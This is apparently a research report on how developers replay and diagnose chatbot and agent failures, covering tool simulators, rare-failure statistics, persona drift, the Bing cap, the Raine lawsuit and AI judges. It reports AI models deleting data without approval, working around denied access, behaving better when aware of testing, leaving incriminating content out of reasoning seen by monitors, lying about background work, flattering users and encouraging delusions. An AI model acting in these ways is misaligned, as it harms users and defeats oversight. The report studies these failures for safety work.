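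Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the result that each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff and gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
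- a searchable database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with newer models, it was about 42%.

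Simulated runs can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. If the real tools deny access in one task out of 500 and the simulator never does, a judge will rarely notice, but the simulation will contain no cases of an agent getting around a denied request. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks is therefore a better check, and it produced rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in the real traffic.

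The simulator is also likely to be least reliable on tasks where the new model differs most from the old one, because the original run helps less once the new model takes a different path. New kinds of failure are also most likely to appear in these tasks.

OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as coding agents. The newer model more often took serious actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size, which is good evidence that the simulation is accurate. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings caused part of the increase, and has seen stronger effects with system prompts that emphasize persistence. Such a failure would result from the interaction between training and the product layer.

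OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions in 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but better instructions may have contributed to it, since each model ran with its own system prompt.

GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved better because it was aware of being tested. Its written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed it, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, unless it was often missing from the written reasoning.

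Replayed chats had raised less concern that the model could tell it was being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

OpenAI's monitor flags misalignment based on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information. The fall in flags could therefore be partly due to the monitor missing more failures. To test this, people could label a sample of replayed tasks from both models based on the actions taken and their results rather than the reasoning.

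### Failures too rare to measure

A replay can only find failures that occur in its sample. If a failure has probability *p* in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a fraction *p* of replies, a developer has to replay about 3/*p* chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the example of 100,000 replayed public chats, which have a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs in about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would require about 30 million chats, and has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

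Seeing a type of failure once is much easier than measuring a change in its rate. A company would need about 2.4 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 100,000 replies at the usual 5% significance threshold. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

An audit can miss rare kinds of failure, so Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to find it in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed they would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times. This gave a threshold of 2.9 cases per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 expected cases of each kind. The audit found no new kind of failure.

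That result assumes that the audit misses no behaviour that appears more than ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. This was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers also already knew that the behaviour existed when they ran this check.

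The researchers suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about self-harm, which make up 2% of the total, and affects one in 2,000 replies in those conversations. The overall rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about one case. A sample of the same size from self-harm conversations alone would contain about 50, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.02 would recover the overall rate. The engineers would first have to guess where the failure occurs, and they would still miss failures that depend on a feature the old model never had.

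## How far users steer a model in long conversations

OpenAI's replay regenerates one reply at a time, but some failures develop over dozens of turns as the user and the model respond to each other. Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, about a week after it opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users. Prakash (2023) recounts a *Washington Post* exchange in which Bing claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist.

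Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, people could provoke Bing into replies it was not designed to give. It explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also reported that 71% of users had given Bing's answers a thumbs-up that week, so the ratings gave little sign of a problem.

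Days later, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Its *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

A fall in bad replies after the cap would have been consistent with both of Microsoft's explanations, but also with a third, that the people who held very long chats were mostly testers and reporters trying to unsettle the chatbot. A shorter chat also gives the model fewer chances to fail. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 50-turn chat has a 4.9% chance of containing a bad reply and a 5-turn chat has a 0.5% chance, even though the model gets no worse as the chat goes on.

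Engineers could have separated the effect of length from that of provocation by replaying the same message after 40 turns of insults, after 40 turns of ordinary search questions, and after a short version of each. Failures after the long run of search questions would point to length, and failures after the short run of insults would point to provocation. Microsoft reported no such test in either post.

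The cap also changed only the product around the model, so it could make failures rarer without changing whatever in the model's training led it to copy a hostile tone. Even a simple comparison of the weeks before and after would have been hard to interpret, because Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a setting for the chatbot's tone in the same update.

### Measuring drift from the default character

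*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model moves from its default character during a conversation and how well the user's messages predict that movement. It covers three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They first needed a scale. They had each model answer 240 questions in its normal manner, then answer them again while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. From the model's activations during these replies they calculated a direction:

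*v* = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in character

The position of any later reply is its projection onto *v*. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its normal one, and a low value means the model has drifted towards some other persona.

Three models more capable than those under test (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to their default character in the coding and writing conversations but drifted well away from it in the emotional and philosophical ones. This happened with every combination of tested model and simulated user.

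Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and fitted a regression to see how well they predicted the model's replies. The messages explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message, rather than on its previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

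The larger figures may mostly reflect differences between topics. Suppose the replies in a coding chat have positions of 9, 10, 9 and 10, and those in an emotional chat have positions of 2, 3, 2 and 3. Knowing only which chat a message belongs to would explain 98% of the variance in position, but none of the movement from one turn to the next. The regression is therefore good evidence that the subject of a conversation predicts how the model behaves, but much weaker evidence that a particular message moved it. The 10% figure also doesn't prove that users have little effect, because movement between turns includes random variation that no message could predict.

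Low positions more often followed messages such as emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Practical questions had the opposite effect. In one case study, the researchers told Qwen to play an unethical character, and it answered several harmful questions. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

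Drift predicts harm only moderately well. When the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. A model playing an angel was about as far from its default character as one playing a demon, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

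### Holding the user's words fixed

Lu and colleagues also changed the model's internal state while leaving the user's messages alone. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer and *v* has length 1, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units toward the default assistant. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing.

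In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. When the researchers replayed the messages with capping, Qwen expressed doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour. In two other conversations, simulated users withdrew from everyone except the chatbot. Both Qwen and Llama encouraged this without capping, but with capping they suggested contact with other people.

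The user's words were identical in both versions, so the difference came from the model. These conversations became harmful through an interaction effect. The messages pushed the model away from its default character, and nothing in its training kept it in that character. On 1,100 role-play prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the best capping settings cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' overall performance on four standard tests.

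None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, and no real person took part in the 15-turn conversations. There are also too few case studies to show how often capping would change the course of a conversation.

### When users react to the model

Lu and colleagues found that replaying the same messages did not greatly disrupt the conversations. But the simulated user in the capped version still wrote as though it had received the original, encouraging replies. A person who received a cautious answer on the third turn might have written something different on the fourth.

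This is the adaptation problem, which also complicates the prefix shift in OpenAI's replays. An analyst who treats the user's messages as fixed will attribute to the user things that the model provoked.

In an example with invented figures, many people tell a chatbot they are thinking of leaving their jobs. The chatbot's old model encourages 60% of them and its new model 10%. Half of the people who receive encouragement come back with a riskier plan, compared with a tenth of those who receive caution. Both models endorse 40% of the riskier plans they receive, and each endorsement counts as a failure.

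| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return with a riskier plan | 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% | 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14% |
| Conversations that end in failure | 34% × 0.4 = 13.6% | 14% × 0.4 = 5.6% |

In actual use, the new model more than halves the failures, because fewer users go on to propose a risky plan. An engineer who replayed only the last message of the old conversations would miss this improvement and find that both models fail in 13.6% of them. The models would look equally good, and the users with risky plans would look like the cause of the failures.

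### Finding the turn that changed the outcome

One remedy is to replay a conversation from each turn in succession. Engineers cut the log after a given message, let the model and a simulated user continue from there a few hundred times, and record how often the conversation ends badly. They then move the cut to the next message and repeat. For a short conversation, the results might look like this:

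| Log cut after | Continuations that end badly | Change |
|---|---|---|
| User's first message | 4% | |
| Model's first reply | 5% | +1 |
| User's second message | 7% | +2 |
| Model's second reply | 22% | +15 |
| User's third message | 30% | +8 |
| Model's third reply (the failure) | 100% | +70 |

The last jump is the largest, but it mostly reflects chance, since the model would have failed in 30% of runs from that point and this was one of them. The second reply is more informative because it tripled the risk, although a grader who read it alone might have found nothing wrong with it. To confirm that it mattered, engineers would substitute a more careful second reply and check whether the later risk fell.

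This method partly solves the adaptation problem. The 22% already accounts for what users tend to write after such a reply, so we attribute to the user's third message only the 8 points by which it was riskier than expected. With a fixed transcript, we would attribute the whole message's effect to the user.

The accuracy of the answer depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Engineers can compare its messages with what real people wrote at similar points, but people in distress may be the hardest to imitate. The method also takes a lot of computation. A 15-turn conversation has 30 places to cut, so 200 continuations from each would require about 6,000 simulated conversations.

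### The same simulated user with different models

A second remedy is to have the same simulated user, with the same background and aims, talk to several models and respond freely to each. The results then include each model's effect on the user.

In Anthropic's automated audit, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario across dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another model grades the transcript. In results Anthropic published in December 2025, its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. The simulated user had the same instructions for every model, so a gap this large is hard to attribute to the user.

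For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported three further tests, all without Claude's system prompt. The figures are the shares of appropriate responses:

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn scenario | Continuation of a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

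Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 points apart on single messages but 30 points apart in multi-turn scenarios, so a company that tested only single messages would have missed most of the difference.

Some of the fall from the first column to the second could come from having more chances to fail. If a scenario contained ten risky messages and each reply had the single-message success rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed on all ten 87% of the time, close to its actual 86%. Opus 4.1 would do so 75% of the time, well above its actual 56%, which would suggest that the older model became less reliable as conversations went on. But ten is an assumed number, and Anthropic graded multi-turn scenarios on additional points, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions.

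### Continuing old conversations with newer models

The last column of the table comes from a third kind of test, which measures whether a model can correct course. Anthropic took real conversations in which users had disclosed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and which those users had submitted through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the conversations badly. Anthropic asked newer models to continue from the middle, with the old replies presented as their own.

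This is harder than starting fresh, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written already. Opus 4.5 nevertheless responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1, so whatever pressure these users had put on the model did not make a bad reply inevitable. Both models saw the same user messages and earlier replies, and neither had a system prompt, so training best explains the 55-point difference.

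The test cannot show how many of the remaining 9% of failures come from the users and how many from the older models, because the prefix contains both sides of the conversation. Engineers could try to separate the two by replacing the old replies with better ones, but then the user's later messages might no longer make sense. Comparing the last two columns doesn't separate them either. Opus 4.5 scored higher on the supposedly harder test, which suggests that the two sets of conversations differ in difficulty or grading.

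Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the results were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushing back, a tendency that some users can find excessive and that Anthropic had reduced in Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, Opus 4.5 did very well in the simulated audit, where it wrote every reply itself, and poorly when it continued conversations containing an older model's replies. A low rate of sycophancy in new conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will correct course once a conversation has gone wrong.

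### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawyers are now also arguing over whether the user or the model led a conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they use his chat logs to argue that the product was defective. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding his distress to it by late autumn. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his most harmful thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information that it should have withheld.

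They also blame two changes to OpenAI's rules. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. After the second change, their son's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

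Fortune (2025) reports that the user mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The mention counts suggest that the chatbot discussed suicide more than the user did, but they are weak evidence that it steered the conversations toward it. A chatbot's replies are often longer than the user's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The flags are more informative because they show that part of the product detected the danger while the conversations continued.

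OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards by disguising his intentions.

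The family disputes this account of who steered whom. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot itself suggested the pretext he used, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, which summarizes another outlet's report. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

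OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published three months before that filing, acknowledges that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI was not describing this case, but the pattern would make both sides' evidence compatible, since a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still give dangerous replies as the conversation grew. The total number of referrals matters less than whether they became rarer over time, which the logs could show without any replay.

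OpenAI has since reported new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

The case has moved slowly. In February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 others over the Raines' opposition and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In early August, the coordinating judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability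 cases* (2026).

### What a replay could test in the Raine case

OpenAI could test several of the disputed claims by counterfactual replay.

| Disputed claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The February 2025 rule change made replies more dangerous | The model and instructions from before and after the change, on the same prefixes |
| Safeguards weakened as conversations grew | The same message in a new chat and after the logged history |
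| Stored details from earlier chats made replies worse | The same prefixes with and without the memory notes |
| He obtained unsafe replies only by disguising his purpose | The same prefixes with and without the disguise |

These tests would require the versions of GPT-4o that he used, along with the system prompts, memory notes and blocking software from that time. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew would be the wrong model, because it was released about two weeks after his death.

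The alleged rule change of May 2024 would be harder to test, since it came five days before GPT-4o launched. If OpenAI applied the new rule through training, every version of GPT-4o may have it. An older model would differ in many other ways, so OpenAI might have to train a new version under the old rule.

Testing the requests without the disguise would also leave part of the dispute unresolved. If the unsafe replies disappeared, OpenAI could show that the safeguards worked on plain requests. But if the chatbot had suggested the disguise, its earlier reply would be one of the causes. The full log should show whether the user or the chatbot suggested it first.

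A replay cannot show why he used ChatGPT more after February 2025. The rule change may have encouraged him, or his condition may have worsened for other reasons and led him to write more. OpenAI could check whether use also rose then among other users who had mentioned self-harm. A rise would support the family's argument but would not prove that the change affected their son.

A replay also cannot establish what he would have written or done if the chatbot had answered differently. A simulated teenager could show how conversations like his tend to develop, but no one could check that it responded as he would have. His earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because an existing risk and a harmful reply can both contribute to the same death.

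The other lawsuits may help with the claims about the product. In their petition to combine the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. If so, experts could replay many people's conversations under the same changes and get more reliable estimates than from one person's logs. But the plaintiffs are suing because they or their relatives were harmed, so their logs cannot show how often similar conversations end safely. Estimating that would require a random sample of users who had written similar messages.

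## AI judges that sort model errors from user misuse

Lawyers in the Raine case can read one teenager's chats line by line. OpenAI's staff can't do that for millions of conversations, so they also use AI models to find failures and diagnose them. Sheahan describes one such method, which starts from a form of implicit feedback:

1. A reasoning model, called the judge, looks through past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse.
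2. The judge considers whether something ChatGPT did could explain the change, and quotes evidence from the conversation.
3. It scores the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7.
4. AI models group the problems by theme, which shows staff the patterns in a model's behaviour.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsens have double the rate of Model Spec violations, so they are a good place to look for violations, but most violations may occur in other conversations. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these have twice the violation rate of the rest, they contain only 18% of all violations. The doubled rate also doesn't prove that violations upset users. A longer conversation gives the user more time to get annoyed and the model more chances to break a rule, so length could explain part of the link.

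Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges on a mix of real conversations and ones in which testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, on two measures. One was calibration, or how closely the judge's severity scores matched those of human experts. The other was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that the judge flags):

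F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test set contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. For a judge that flags 90% of bad replies and 5% of good ones, 95% of flags would be correct if half the replies were bad, but only 15% would be correct if one reply in 100 were bad.

### Cause and fault in three conversations

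A label such as "model error" or "user misuse" can be causal, indicating what change would have prevented a failure, or normative, indicating who broke which rule. OpenAI's rules for users are in its Usage Policies, not the Model Spec.

Some judges' instructions combine the question of whether an error caused the failure with the question of how serious it was. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents deal with emotional users, the judge attributes each error to the agent or the user. It counts an agent's error as critical if the error caused the failure or violated an important policy. An agent that broke an important policy without affecting the outcome would therefore get the same label as one that made the task fail.

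The spreadsheet macro deleted entire rows for at least two reasons. The user didn't make clear whether the code should clear certain cells or remove the whole row. Clearer wording would probably have prevented the loss, as would a clarifying question from ChatGPT or a macro that made a backup first. An unclear request breaks no rule, but under the Model Spec, the model should state its assumptions and ask questions when appropriate. Sheahan classes the reply as a minor violation.

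In another conversation, a user wanted help rewriting increasingly intense messages that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished version anyway. Both the user's request and ChatGPT's compliance contributed to the final message. If the user meant to mislead the recipient, OpenAI treats the case as human misuse under its Usage Policies. ChatGPT's response probably did not violate the Model Spec, though that depends on whether the user had expressed an intent to scam.

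The judge can't tell from the transcript alone whether the user had that intent, because someone in real need might send the same message. If the judge wrongly labels the conversation "misuse", OpenAI could act against the account of a user who broke no policy. Engineers who accept the label may also overlook ChatGPT's failure to stick to its own warning, which they could perhaps fix through training. OpenAI found this conversation partly by luck. The judge flagged it because the pleas for money suggested the user was in distress.

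A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to do some work in the background. It kept giving delivery times, then admitted that it could not do the work. The user had caused none of this, and ChatGPT had clearly broken the Model Spec's rule against lying, but why it did so is less clear. Training may have rewarded confident promises, or the system prompt may not have explained which tools the model had. The judge inferred from ChatGPT's contradictions that it could not work in the background. If the product had offered a background tool that crashed, the user's complaint might have looked much the same, but the product would have needed the fix.

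The macro is probably the most typical of the three. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had an AI classifier look for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. It found some in 49.7% of them and assigned it to these sources:

| Source of the friction | Share | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
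| User | 19.4% | Unclear requests (18.8%), hostile intent (0.6%) |
| Model | 38.6% | Limited ability (28.5%), invented facts (8.3%) |
| Both | 42.0% | An unclear request that the model then misread |

The shares are rough, partly because the researchers checked each of the classifier's categories against human labels on only ten conversations. They rewrote the classifier's instructions until its accuracy on those same ten rose from 56% to 100%. Even on ten fresh conversations, a classifier that is right only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The three shares also add up to 100%, so any friction from the product layer must be counted under the user, the model or both.

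### Why a diagnosis is a hypothesis

An AI judge reads only one conversation, so it can't tell how the model would have answered a clearer request, or how often the model handles the same request well. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper cites an earlier study of AI agents that counted poor checking of results as a type of failure but also found it often in successful runs. A judge that reads only failed runs could easily blame poor checking for all of them.

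Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to back such labels with counterfactual replay. They had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures, and each coder found at most three in which researchers restored a working state and continued with the same agent.

The judge may also lack the system prompt. A judge that read only Grok's public threads, for example, could not have traced Grok's praise of Hitler to the retired instructions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing information on 220 failed runs by AI agents. An AI investigator identified the decisive step in 30% of the runs when it had full records, and in 17% when it lacked the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

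The role assigned in a judge's instructions can also change its verdict. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 failed exchanges between a person and an AI agent and deliberately left the cause ambiguous. They asked each model to choose between an internal fault in the agent and an external cause, such as vague instructions. GPT-5 blamed the agent in 94 cases when its role was an outside auditor, but in 73 when its role was the agent reviewing its own work.

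GPT-5.1 was more consistent and blamed the agent in 94 cases under both roles. Since the exchanges had no correct answer, this doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 is biased against agents. But a company that switched judges, or reworded the judge's role, could see its share of "model errors" change by 20 points while its product stayed the same.

### How often models find the responsible step

Researchers have tested failure diagnosis mostly on AI agents, whose logs divide neatly into steps. The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the earliest step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in the first tests, models identified the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

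Newer models do better but still miss about half or more. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these success rates:

| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
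| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The ranking on long logs is weak evidence of which model is better. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, and if so, the best and worst models in the table differ by four logs.

A high score on such a benchmark can be misleading too. On the test sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always picking the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. They also replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and could verify a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible. On the 66 failures with a verified step, picking the last step did little better than chance.

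Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by whether acting on it works, without using labels. They collected 62 failures by small AI models doing office tasks for a simulated online shop. Each of 13 stronger models read the log of a failure and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to that point, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They then subtracted the agent's success rate when it repeated its original action from its success rate with the replacement, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help.

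The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. No pairwise difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test measures useful repairs, which may not be at the step where the problem began.

Individual diagnoses were less stable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step as before in 74% of them. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to quality. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, but tied for seventh on repairs.

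In ordinary chats, the equivalent task is to find the user message that the model misread. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) treats the model's understanding as a list of notes about what the user wants. After the user rejects a suggestion, the method estimates the probability that each remaining option is what the user wanted, then scores each note by the total probability of the options it rules out.

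Suppose a travel assistant has noted "before 6 p.m." and "nonstop", and the user rejects the flight it suggests. If the flights after 6 p.m. have a total probability of 70% and those with a stop 20%, the assistant should check the departure time first. In tests with planted misreadings, the note the method ranked as most likely to be wrong was in fact a misreading in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. But the method assumes that what the user said was right, so it can't detect that the user typed the wrong time.

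### Testing a judge with planted failures

This report suggests testing judges on failures that engineers create deliberately, so that the cause is known. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, created such failures by replaying the start of a successful agent run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark kept only errors that turned success into failure. This process produced 12,326 failed runs.

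For a chatbot, engineers could start with conversations that usually go well when replayed. They could plant a model error by keeping the user's message and swapping in a model trained to have a particular fault, or plant a user-caused failure by leaving the model unchanged and making the message ambiguous or misleading. They would use only the changes that reliably produced a bad reply, then give the judge the same information it gets in normal use.

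The results form a confusion matrix, a table of true causes against the judge's verdicts. These figures are invented:

| True cause | Judge blames the model | Judge blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model (200 planted failures) | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) |
| User (200 planted failures) | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |

Now suppose the judge reads 1,000 real failures and blames the model for 700 of them. If *p* is the true share of model errors, the judge should blame the model in a share of 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.7 gives

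*p* = (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6

The model therefore caused about 600 of the failures and users about 400, rather than 700 and 300. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the model's share runs from about 51% to 69%. The interval widens as the two rates in the denominator get closer, and a judge that blames the model equally often in both rows provides no information about the true share.

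The correction adjusts the totals but does not make individual verdicts more reliable. About 60 of the 300 failures that the judge attributes to users are model errors, and a company that ignored all 300 would leave those errors unfixed.

Unclear requests and misreadings often occur together, so the test also needs to include failures that appear only when both causes are present, and the judge needs a verdict for them. The judge needs another verdict for faults in the system prompt or tools. Engineers then solve one equation per verdict instead of a single equation for *p*.

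The main weakness is that planted failures may be easier to diagnose than natural ones. If the judge identifies only 80% of natural model errors instead of 90%, the true share in the example is 75%, not 60%. Engineers can check this by replaying a sample of real failures with the suspected cause removed, but the replay has to match the live system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of a simulated system from the same snapshot with the same random seed, and the copies always agreed with one another. In one test, however, they differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases because the snapshot had not saved the position of the random number generator.

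## What privacy rules leave open to examination

Staff need the conversation itself to replay a failure or check a judge's diagnosis, but privacy rules may forbid them to read it or require the company to delete it. Anthropic's main compromise is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only summaries of large groups of them. Sharma and colleagues used the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study disempowerment.

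### How Clio works

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations, usually at random.
2. A small Claude model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Anthropic calls these answers facets.
3. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar numbers.
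4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, based on a sample of the answers inside it and some from just outside.
6. A further model rates how private each summary is and removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 in 2024. To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, but 84% of those on harmful topics. They also checked privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of these contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the final summaries.

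These figures come from older models, and the accuracy figures concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, which the 2024 tests did not cover. An analyst has to ask such questions to determine whether the user or the model caused a failure.

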